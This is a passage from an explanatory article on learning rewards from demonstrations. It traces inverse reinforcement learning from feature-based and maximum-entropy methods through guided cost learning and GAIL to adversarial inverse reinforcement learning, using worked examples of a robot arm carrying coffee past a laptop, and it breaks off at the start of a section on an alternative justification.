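# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: learning rewards from demonstrations without hand-written features

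## What does it mean to learn a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from examples of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each state or action, and an agent finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the highest total. In IRL, the data contain states and actions but no rewards (Kang, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, 2026), so the reward function has to be inferred from the behaviour. Economists have long worked on the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in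 *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), is a version of IRL that uses neural networks, so that nobody has to list in advance what matters for the task.

The usual reason to learn a reward from demonstrations is that people can often do a task without being able to write its reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but they did not believe they could assign exact weights to these factors. Engineers in that position tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

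### A cup, a laptop and some definitions

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked twelve people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, keeping the coffee away from a laptop in between. Most of them found this easy. Giving a formula for what they wanted would have been much harder, since few people know how many extra seconds they would accept for a given number of centimetres of clearance.

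A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop. An *action* is something the arm can do next, such as a small turn of each joint. The *dynamics* give the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action. They are deterministic if the same joint command always moves the cup to the same place, and random if the cup sometimes slips in the gripper. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at the edge of the laptop, swing left nine times out of ten". A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is the recorded trajectory of someone performing the task.

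A simple *reward* for this task would be −1 for every moment the cup is above the laptop and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a spill 100 steps away weighs about 37% as much as a spill now. The *value* of a state is the expected discounted total reward from following the policy from there on. The *Q-function* gives the same total for taking a particular action first and then following the policy. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. Suppose that, ignoring discounting, swinging left at the laptop's edge leads to a total reward of 0, carrying straight on leads to −10, and the policy does each half the time. The value of that state is then −5, so swinging left has an advantage of +5 and carrying straight on has an advantage of −5.

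### Rewards built from features

The classical way to make the unknown reward manageable is to assume that it is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured quantities that someone has chosen beforehand:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights, so learning the reward means finding the k weights. Bobu and colleagues used three features for the cup: the squared speed of the motion, the distance from the table, and how far the cup intrudes into a sphere of radius L around the laptop. The last is max(0, L − d), where d is the cup's distance from the laptop. If L is 0.3 metres and a trajectory's recorded points lie 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres from the laptop, only the middle point intrudes, so the laptop feature totals 0.2. With a weight of −10, it contributes −2 to the reward. A trajectory that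 never comes within 0.3 metres gets 0 from this feature.

Abbeel and Ng built their method on a useful consequence of linearity. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of w·φ(s), and since w is constant, it comes outside the sum. So the value equals w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the list of discounted feature totals that policy π produces on average. If the learner finds a policy whose list lies within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε for any weights of length at most 1. The learner can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward without knowing what that reward is.

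The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It searches for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to be optimal for those weights, and repeats until no weights leave a margin above ε. Some random mixture of these policies then matches the demonstrator's feature totals. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

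Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated each of five driving styles, some deliberately bad, for two minutes. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy, and the learned weight on collisions was positive. For the careful style, the collision feature was zero or nearly zero for both, and the weight was negative. These signs make sense, but the theory doesn't guarantee them, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, all behaviour is optimal under a reward that is zero everywhere.

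### The maximum-entropy model

Matching feature totals leaves a second thing open, which is that many different mixtures of policies have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled on one by a principle from statistics: among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated totals, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible. It has no preferences beyond those that the matching forces on it. When the dynamics are deterministic, the answer has a simple form:

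P(trajectory) = exp(total reward) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Say the cup has just two possible routes, with a reward of 1 for going round the laptop and 0 for going over it. The exponentials are 2.718 and 1, and Z is 3.718. The model predicts the route round the laptop with probability 0.73 and the route over it with probability 0.27. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 6 and 5 would give the same answer, and trajectories with equal rewards are always equally likely.

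This is one way of being *Boltzmann-rational*, which means choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Many authors multiply the reward by a coefficient β. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach optimal. In the two-route case, β = 5 raises the probability of choosing the better route from 0.73 to 0.99. The model allows for some noise of this kind, but people also depart from optimal behavior in other ways.

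Learning means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the expected totals under the current model. If the model's trajectories intrude on the laptop more than the people's did, the weight on intrusion becomes more negative. The weights stop changing when the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also holds here.

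With random dynamics the formula is only an approximation. Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities and assume that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. This can go wrong because the probability of an action then depends on the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow it. For example, a certain reward of 1 and an even gamble between 0 and 2 have the same average reward, but the average exponential is 2.72 for the certain reward and 4.19 for the gamble, so the model gives the gamble a probability of 61%.

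A later form, maximum *causal* entropy, avoids this. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a demonstrator who maximises the expected return plus an entropy bonus for keeping choices varied. This model averages over chance before taking the exponential, so the gamble and the sure thing are equally likely. AIRL also builds on this model. In each state, the probability of an action is exp(Q) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions, where Q and the value now include the entropy bonus. As Kang shows, the value of a state becomes the logarithm of that sum. With two actions whose Q is 1 and 0, the probabilities are again 0.73 and 0.27, and the value is log 3.718 = 1.31. The advantage of the better action is 1 − 1.31 = −0.31, which is the logarithm of 0.73. Under this model, the advantage of an action equals the log of its probability.

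### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

A learner could instead fit a policy directly, by supervised learning from states to actions. Whether learning a reward is better depends on what changes afterwards. Suppose someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table. A policy copied from the old demonstrations still swings the arm left where the laptop used to be. A reward that penalises closeness to the laptop is still correct, so the arm can use it to plan a new route. Abbeel and Ng cited the founding assumption of reinforcement learning, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Fu, Luo and Levine also regard a policy as less transferable than a reward. Demonstrations with the laptop in many different places could teach a copied policy to cope as well, but people would have to provide them.

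Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this reuse with data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as some 300,000 states and learned a single set of weights on features such as road type, speed and turns. They used the same weights for every destination, although each destination makes a slightly different problem. On trips held out of training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the route with the shortest expected travel time. The best other model that learned from the drivers reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning a reward and only a little from the maximum-entropy model.

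Economists want to know people's preferences for much the same purpose. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. Because the tax has hardly changed, past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. The study estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute how the same people would behave under other taxes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a reward with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

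### When a feature is missing

All of this assumes that the list of features contains what the person cares about. Suppose the list for the cup has only speed and distance from the table. Take two trajectories with the same speeds and heights, one passing over the laptop and the other beside it. Their feature totals are equal, so w·φ is equal for any weights, and the model must give both trajectories the same probability. If twelve out of twelve people take the clear side, no weights can explain that preference. If the clear side is also the longer route, the only way to make it more likely is to penalize extra motion less, or even reward it, and an arm trained on that reward would make detours where there is nothing to avoid.

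Bobu and colleagues tested the same failure with a different missing feature. Their system had features for speed, the table and the laptop, but they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of those features covered. The system estimated β together with the weights, because if every choice of weights makes the person look random, the feature list is probably at fault. This worked in the simple case, where probability spread evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. When people were instead asked to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to the correct weights with high confidence.

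Bobu and colleagues then changed where the person stood. Some of the routes that avoided the person now happened to avoid the laptop too, and from one of these the system inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. This seems the more worrying outcome, since nothing in the fit reveals the mistake. They expect such confusion to become more common as the set of possible rewards grows more expressive, because some wrong reward will then usually fit, and only much more human input can rule it out.

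The harm from missing features depends on how much of the reward they account for. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward is w·φ plus a remainder that the features φ don't capture, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by an amount at most proportional to the remainder's largest magnitude. Leaving out a slight preference therefore does little harm, but leaving out a strong one, such as not damaging a laptop, can do much more.

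Designers can list more features, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, consider it impossible to write down in advance every feature that users of a real robot might care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, still assume a linear reward for a robot arm, with candidate features that may come from a designer, from learning or from a language model. Even when a feature is on the list, demonstrations may not show whether it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) that if a person's demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances, the robot cannot tell whether the distance was unimportant to them or whether they were busy keeping the cup upright.

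Abbeel and Ng noted that a weighted sum of features could express any reward if every state-action pair had its own feature. But the number of features would then grow with the size of the problem, and so would the number of demonstrations needed for their guarantee. They left open how to learn rewards that are not linear in the features and how to construct the features automatically.

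## How did neural networks replace hand-written features?

A neural network offers an answer to both questions that Abbeel and Ng left open. It is a function with many adjustable parameters, written θ, that takes in a raw description of the state and outputs a reward. Its inner layers can form useful features along the way. The maximum-entropy model works unchanged with such a reward, since exp(total reward)/Z makes sense whether or not the reward is a weighted sum. The difficulty is working out how to adjust θ.

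### The maximum-entropy gradient

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) fits the weighted-sum version by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. The same recipe works for a network. Write R(τ) for the total reward that the network gives to a trajectory τ. The model gives τ the probability exp(R(τ))/Z, and the logarithm of this is R(τ) − log Z, so the quantity to maximise is

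L(θ) = (average of R(τ) over the demonstrations) − log Z

Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories. By the chain rule, the gradient of log Z is the sum of exp(R(τ))·∇R(τ) over all trajectories, divided by Z. But exp(R(τ))/Z is the model's probability for τ, so this is just the average of ∇R(τ) over the behaviour that the current reward would produce. Hence

∇L(θ) = (average of ∇R(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R(τ) over behaviour under the current reward)

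When R is a weighted sum of features, ∇R(τ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory τ, and the formula becomes Ziebart and colleagues' rule for matching those totals. If R is a neural network instead, ∇R(τ) measures how much the total reward changes with each of the network's parameters, which standard software can compute.

Suppose nine out of ten people carry the cup round the laptop and one carries it over, and the current rewards of the two routes are 1 and 0. The model then gives the routes probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The update pushes the reward of the route round the laptop up with strength 0.9 − 0.73 = 0.17, and pushes the other down equally hard. The updates stop when the rewards differ by log 9, about 2.2, because the model's probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.1.

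The average over demonstrations is easy to compute because there are usually only a few dozen. The average over the model's behaviour involves every possible trajectory, about a trillion with just four actions and 20 steps, and it changes whenever θ does. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call Z intractable when the states and actions are many or continuous and the dynamics are unknown.

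### Solving the control problem at every update

If the learner knows the dynamics and the states are few enough to list, dynamic programming can compute the expected number of visits to each state without listing trajectories. A backward pass computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and this gives the policy. A forward pass then starts from the initial state and uses the policy and the dynamics to compute the expected visits.

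Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined these passes with a neural network. For each state, their algorithm subtracts the model's expected number of visits from the number in the demonstrations. If people pass through a grid cell 0.4 times per trip on average and the model's expected number is 0.7, the difference is −0.3, and the network should lower its reward there. Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, turns these differences into a change in θ. The algorithm then solves the control problem again with the new reward.

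They tested the method on small grid worlds, with computer-generated demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In one of these worlds, each cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this, because the reward rises at four, drops at five and returns to zero at six. The network reconstructed the reward accurately, but the linear model could not. A more flexible method based on Gaussian processes needed more demonstrations, because it gave inaccurate rewards for colour patterns missing from the demonstrations.

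In that test the network still received well-chosen features, the colours of the nine neighbouring cells. Wulfmeier and colleagues then gave the network only the contents of each cell, with layers that could combine neighbouring cells. This version needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the network with the ideal features.

This approach doesn't work for most robots. Rawat and Rust give the number of operations in one backward sweep as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a grid of 32 by 32 cells and five actions, that is about five million operations, which is manageable. But an arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, and allowing just ten values for each gives 10¹⁴ states. The learner would also have to know the dynamics in advance, including what happens when a plate touches a rack.

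Road networks are easier to work with, since the map supplies the dynamics. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) scales to hundreds of millions of states by compressing the road graph and splitting the work by region. The method's planning horizon controls the trade-off between a deterministic planner that needs little compute and a stochastic policy that is more robust but needs more.

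### Sampling instead of solving

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) instead estimated Z from samples, using importance sampling, which reweights samples to correct for drawing them from the wrong distribution. The paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

In the two-route example, the route round the laptop has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, so Z is 2.72 + 1 = 3.72. The learner estimates Z by sampling routes, dividing exp(reward) by the probability with which it chose each route, and averaging the results. If it samples each route half the time, the two values are 2.72/0.5 = 5.44 and 1/0.5 = 2, which average 3.72. If it goes round the laptop only 1% of the time, the average is still right in the long run, but about 99 samples in 100 give 1.01 and the remaining one gives 272, so the estimate from a small batch will usually be about 1. If the learner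 chooses the routes with the model's own probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, every sample gives 3.72 and one sample is enough.

So the best policy to sample from is the one that the current reward would produce, and this is also the policy that the learner wants in the end. Earlier sampling methods drew from a fixed distribution, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning improves the sampling policy and the reward together, by repeating these steps:

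1. Run the current policy a few times and store the trajectories.
2. Update the reward network on random batches of demonstrations and stored trajectories, giving each trajectory a weight proportional to exp(R(τ)) divided by the probability of sampling it.
3. Improve the policy a little on the current reward plus an entropy bonus, with a limit on how far it may change.

The learner does not need to know the dynamics, because the same transition probabilities appear in the model's probability for a trajectory and in the sampling probability, and they cancel in the ratio. The most computationally demanding part is also smaller, since each round needs one small policy improvement rather than a full solution. In the second step, the learner also counts the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise the network can raise the reward of the demonstrations without raising the estimate of Z, and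 Finn and colleagues found that the objective then frequently became unbounded with small batches.

Guided cost learning was tested on a real robot, a PR2. For each task, a person gave 25 to 30 demonstrations by moving the robot's arm by hand. One task was to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. A hand-written reward for this task produced motion so aggressive that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, while an earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution never did. The other task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. Guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the earlier method. A version that used a quadratic function of the inputs as its reward, instead of a neural network, never poured successfully, so the network was needed for this task.

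Some hand-written knowledge remained. For the plate, the network's input was the gripper's position and speed relative to the target slot, and someone had to know that these mattered. For pouring, the input included features that another network had extracted from camera images. Finn and colleagues also tried using raw pixels as input, but this failed because too many rewards fitted the demonstrations. To narrow the choice, they added two penalties, one for abrupt changes in the reward along a trajectory and one for any fall in the reward as a demonstration goes on. The second penalty suits tasks that consist of reaching a goal but makes little sense for others.

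The learned reward was also only partly reusable. With the reward fixed, a new policy trained for new rack positions placed the plate every time, but a new policy for pouring succeeded only 34% of the time. The 84.7% came from continuing to learn the reward while training on the new cup position. Finn and colleagues concluded that the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only near the behaviour the policy has sampled. This is a weakness because reuse is the main reason to learn a reward and not just a policy.

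### The link with adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of two networks. The generator produces samples, such as images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the generator so that the discriminator misclassifies its output. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the sample's probability under the real data and q is its probability under the generator.

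Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is a network of this kind. The generator is the policy and the real data are the demonstrations. Here q needs no estimating, because the learner can compute how probable its own policy made each trajectory. Only p is unknown, and the maximum-entropy model supplies a form for it:

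D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ))

where f(τ) = R(τ) − log Z and π(τ) is the policy's probability of the trajectory.

The discriminator maximises the average of log D over the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's trajectories. Differentiating gives the average of (1 − D)·∇R over the demonstrations minus the average of D·∇R over the policy's trajectories. This equals the average of ∇R over the demonstrations minus the average of 2D·∇R over an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy trajectories. Since 2D equals exp f / (½ exp f + ½π), which is the importance weight for sampling from that mixture, training the discriminator follows the maximum-entropy gradient. If log Z is trained as one more parameter, its best value makes the weights average 1, which gives the importance-sampling estimate of Z.

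The policy's side matches too. From the formula for D, D/(1 − D) = exp f / π, so

log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = f(τ) − log π(τ)

The right-hand side, averaged over the policy's own trajectories, is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus the constant log Z. Maximising this average is therefore the ordinary maximum-entropy control problem.

Since the learner can compute π(τ), it could also fit the policy to the demonstrations directly. Finn and colleagues argue that this goes wrong when the policy is too simple to represent everything people did, because direct fitting spreads the policy's probability over all the demonstrations and the space between them. If half the people pass to the left of the laptop and half to the right, but the policy can only represent a single route with some scatter around it, the best direct fit goes over the middle of the laptop. A policy trained on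 a learned reward would instead settle on one side, provided the reward is flexible enough to give the middle a low value.

### GAIL keeps the policy and discards the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants the policy should learn a reward at all. They derived their method, GAIL, by studying what happens when IRL is followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. If IRL can choose any reward, with no penalty for complexity, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The reward is then only a set of Lagrange multipliers, numbers that an optimiser adjusts until the two occupancy measures match.

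Exactly matching the occupancy measures is not useful with a limited number of demonstrations, because the policy could never enter a state that the demonstrations missed. Ho and Ermon therefore minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. This divergence is zero when the two agree and, up to a constant, equals the best score a classifier could achieve in telling them apart. The algorithm runs the policy, trains an ordinary classifier on single state-action pairs, and then improves the policy with the reward −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. The reward rises with D. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) On simulated control tasks, the learned policies usually performed nearly as well as the demonstrator.

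The cup example is the easiest way to see what happens to the reward, if we treat the choice of route as a single action. The demonstrators go round the laptop 90% of the time.

| Policy goes round the laptop | D for going round | D for going over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 99% of the time | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These are the values of p/(p + q). When the policy goes round the laptop too often, the discriminator gives a higher score to carrying coffee over it, because the policy does that too rarely. When the policy matches the demonstrators, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. The discriminator's output is a good signal for correcting a policy but a useless reward, because a new policy trained on a constant reward won't learn to prefer any behaviour. Yu and colleagues, one of whom co-invented GAIL, give this as the reason nobody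 can extract a reward from it.

With the structured discriminator, D also ends at 0.5. But f equals log 0.9 for one route and log 0.1 for the other whatever the policy does, because the formula accounts for the policy's probabilities separately. These values differ by log 9, as in the maximum-entropy solution.

### Which statistics to match

In GAIL, a neural discriminator replaces the list of features as the way to compare the learner with the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon consider a learner that finds the reward on which the demonstrator most outperforms it, then improves on that reward. If the only rewards allowed are weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the largest gap is the distance between the learner's feature totals and the demonstrator's, which is the quantity Abbeel and Ng minimised. With this restriction, the method imitates poorly unless the features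 are very well designed, and on a simulated four-legged walker it did worse than choosing actions at random. A neural discriminator removes the restriction, so it can pick up any difference between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's.

Rawat and Rust give a statistical version of this reading, based on 2023 work by Kaji and colleagues. Economists often fit a model by simulating data from it and adjusting it until certain statistics, called moments, match those of the real data. They have to choose the moments, and a poor choice wastes information. Kaji and colleagues showed that with a logistic discriminator and enough data, adversarial training amounts to matching moments with the best possible weights. Rawat and Rust therefore call the discriminator "an optimal moment selector".

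This holds for large samples, but a few dozen demonstrations is a small one. The statistic that best separates demonstrations from the robot's own attempts may also have nothing to do with the task. Finn and colleagues noted that when a person guides the arm by hand, camera images of the demonstrations differ a great deal from those of the robot's attempts. A discriminator using these images could succeed just by detecting the person.

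### Why whole trajectories give noisy estimates

The 2016 proof treats each trajectory as a single sample, and it was published without experiments on the resulting algorithm. Fu and colleagues were apparently the first to implement the algorithm, and they found that it learned very poorly. They attributed this to the high variance of estimates made from full trajectories.

Part of the trouble is that π(τ) is a product with one factor per step. Suppose that at each step the ratio between the model's probability and the policy's is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. The importance weights hardly differ after one step, but after 1,000 steps a trajectory with 520 of the higher ratios weighs about 3,000 times as much as one with 480, although both counts are common. A few trajectories then dominate the average, and the gradient estimate varies widely from batch to batch.

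A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories also has few examples to learn from. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps give it only 50 labelled examples. Classifying single steps would give it 50,000, though neighbouring steps are similar, so the real gain is smaller. And if an arm moves well for 900 steps and then hits the laptop, a single score for the whole trajectory doesn't show which step was at fault. Guided cost learning still worked on a real robot, probably helped by its penalties and by starting from a controller that already followed the average demonstration. GAIL avoids the problem by classifying single state-action pairs, and AIRL does the same with the structured discriminator.

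## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning work?

AIRL keeps the structured discriminator that Finn, Christiano and colleagues proposed for trajectories, but uses it to classify single steps. For a state s and an action a, the discriminator is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The learner can compute π(a|s), so the classifier has to learn only f. As in the trajectory version, rearranging the formula gives

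log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The left-hand side, the log-odds, is zero when the classifier outputs 1/2 and positive when the step looks more like a demonstration than like the learner's own behaviour. An action may be common in the learner's data only because the current policy takes it often, and the −log π term corrects for this.

### From trajectories to steps

In the trajectory version, the log-odds are the sum of f − log π over all steps, plus a constant. AIRL uses one term of this sum as the log-odds for a single step.

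Kang points out that the best possible classifier for single steps gives a different result. That classifier would also take into account how often the demonstrator and the learner reach the state. Suppose the cup is above the laptop in 1% of the demonstrated steps and in 10% of the learner's. A step that starts there is then probably the learner's, whatever the action. The formula for D has no separate term for this, so f becomes lower by log 10, about 2.3, for every action in that state. This is useful during training because it discourages the learner from states that it visits too often. It also makes f depend on what the learner is currently doing, at least until the learner and the demonstrator visit each state equally often.

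### The training loop

The method starts from a set of recorded demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained network f. It then repeats four steps, which Fu and colleagues give as their Algorithm 1:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Train the classifier by logistic regression to tell demonstrated steps from the policy's steps. For each step, the network supplies f, the policy supplies π(a|s), and the formula turns them into D. The training raises the average of log D on the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) on the policy's steps, and it changes only the parameters of f.
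3. Compute log D − log(1 − D) for each of the policy's steps.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with these numbers as its reward.

The fourth step can use any policy optimisation method. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change the policy. In their experiments with simulated walking and swimming robots, the policy took 10,000 steps in the environment before each update. The loop cannot run on recorded behaviour alone, because the classifier needs fresh examples of what the current policy does.

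### What the policy is rewarded for

By the identity above, the policy's reward is f(s,a) − log π(a|s), which is f plus a bonus that is larger for actions the policy rarely takes. An action taken 90% of the time gets a bonus of 0.11, and one taken 10% of the time gets 2.30. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the bonus is the policy's entropy. This is 0.69 if the policy chooses evenly between two actions, 0.33 if it chooses 90/10, and 0 if it always does the same thing. So the policy maximises the total of f plus its entropy, as in the trajectory version.

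*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that AIRL's signal is the sum of the two usual objectives for training a generator in an adversarial network, log D and −log(1 − D). GAIL uses only −log(1 − D), which is always positive, while AIRL's signal can have either sign.

### One state with two actions

Suppose the arm is at the edge of the laptop and can swing left or carry straight on, and that nothing after this choice matters. The demonstrators swing left 80% of the time. The learner starts by choosing each action half the time. If the classifier is trained to its optimum against this learner, it outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for swinging left and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for carrying straight on.

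We can find f by solving the formula for exp f, which gives π·D/(1 − D). So exp f is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for swinging left and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for carrying straight on. The policy's signal is log 1.6 = +0.47 for swinging left and log 0.4 = −0.92 for carrying straight on, so the next update makes swinging left more common. The table repeats the calculation for other policies, with the value for swinging left first.

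| Learner's policy | D | Policy's signal | exp f | Average signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.615 / 0.286 | +0.47 / −0.92 | 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.22 |
| 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.552 / 0.364 | +0.21 / −0.56 | 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.06 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.457 / 0.800 | −0.17 / +1.39 | 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.09 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 |

If the learner swings left too often, the signal changes sign and pushes it back. Once the learner matches the demonstrators, the classifier does no better than chance, so the signal is zero for both actions and no longer changes the policy. But f is the same in every row, at log 0.8 = −0.22 for swinging left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for carrying straight on, even when D has become uninformative.

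GAIL's best classifier would output the same values of D. In GAIL, though, the network outputs the whole log-odds, shown in the third column, which shrink to zero as the policy improves. In AIRL the network outputs only f, and the program subtracts log π afterwards.

The last column averages the signal over the learner's own choices. The negative of this average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the learner's distribution is from the demonstrators'. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so in this example raising the average signal means imitating the demonstrators more closely.

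### Does the classifier follow the maximum-entropy gradient?

In the example, f reached the right values because there was one state and the classifier was perfect. For larger problems, Fu and colleagues argue in their Appendix A that training the classifier amounts to maximum-entropy IRL. The argument starts like the one for whole trajectories. At each time step, the classifier's gradient is

(average of ∇f over the demonstrations) − (average of 2D·∇f over an equal mixture of demonstrated and policy steps)

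The maximum-entropy gradient has the same first term, so we only need to compare the second terms. As before, 2D equals exp f / (½ exp f + ½π). Multiplying the top and bottom by ρ(s), the probability that the policy is in state s at that time, turns the top into p̂(s,a) = ρ(s)·exp f(s,a) and the bottom into an equal mixture of p̂ and the policy's distribution over state-action pairs. So 2D is again an importance weight that converts an average over the mixture into an average over p̂.

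Maximum-entropy IRL needs the average over a different distribution, p, which contains the steps that an optimal policy for f would take. The substitute, p̂, takes its states from the current policy and its action probabilities from exp f. Fu and colleagues set p̂ equal to p by assuming that the policy is already optimal, meaning that it maximises f plus entropy. The trajectory version did not need this assumption, because there exp f was the model's probability of the whole trajectory and no substitute was necessary.

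An optimal policy turns out not to be enough. Go back to the two actions and suppose that f is 0 for both. Choosing evenly is then optimal. The maximum-entropy gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for swinging left and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for carrying straight on. But exp f is 1 for both actions, so D is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and the classifier's gradient is

- for swinging left, 0.8 × 0.33 − 0.5 × 0.67 = −0.07
- for carrying straight on, 0.2 × 0.33 − 0.5 × 0.67 = −0.27

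The classifier lowers both values, but it lowers the worse action's value more. If f is instead log 0.5 for both actions, the preferences are the same and D is 0.5. The classifier's gradient is then +0.15 and −0.15, half the maximum-entropy gradient.

The two cases differ because exp f sums to 2 over the actions in the first and to 1 in the second. When it sums to 1 in every state, the value of every state is log 1 = 0, so f is its own advantage function and the optimal policy is exp f. The theorem in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explicitly assumes that f is the advantage for some reward. If the policy is also optimal for that reward, the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting, then the classifier's gradient is half the maximum-entropy gradient. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*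 (2024) states the corresponding result for maximum causal entropy. But nothing guarantees that f is an advantage at any point during training, so the *Primer* offers the theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges. People also routinely run AIRL with a discount factor, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Arenz and Neumann (2020) are more critical in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, arguing that the gradients coincide only when the policy also matches the demonstrator perfectly. This is compatible with the theorem because the two results start from different assumptions about f. If the classifier is trained to optimality, exp f equals π only where the classifier can't tell the learner from the demonstrator, and there both gradients are zero. On this view, the derivation in Appendix A shows that the correct solution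 is a fixed point of the algorithm but doesn't explain why the algorithm reaches it.

### A different justification

Arenz and Neumann offer an explanation that does not go through the maximum-entropy gradient. With the best possible classifier, f has a simple form:

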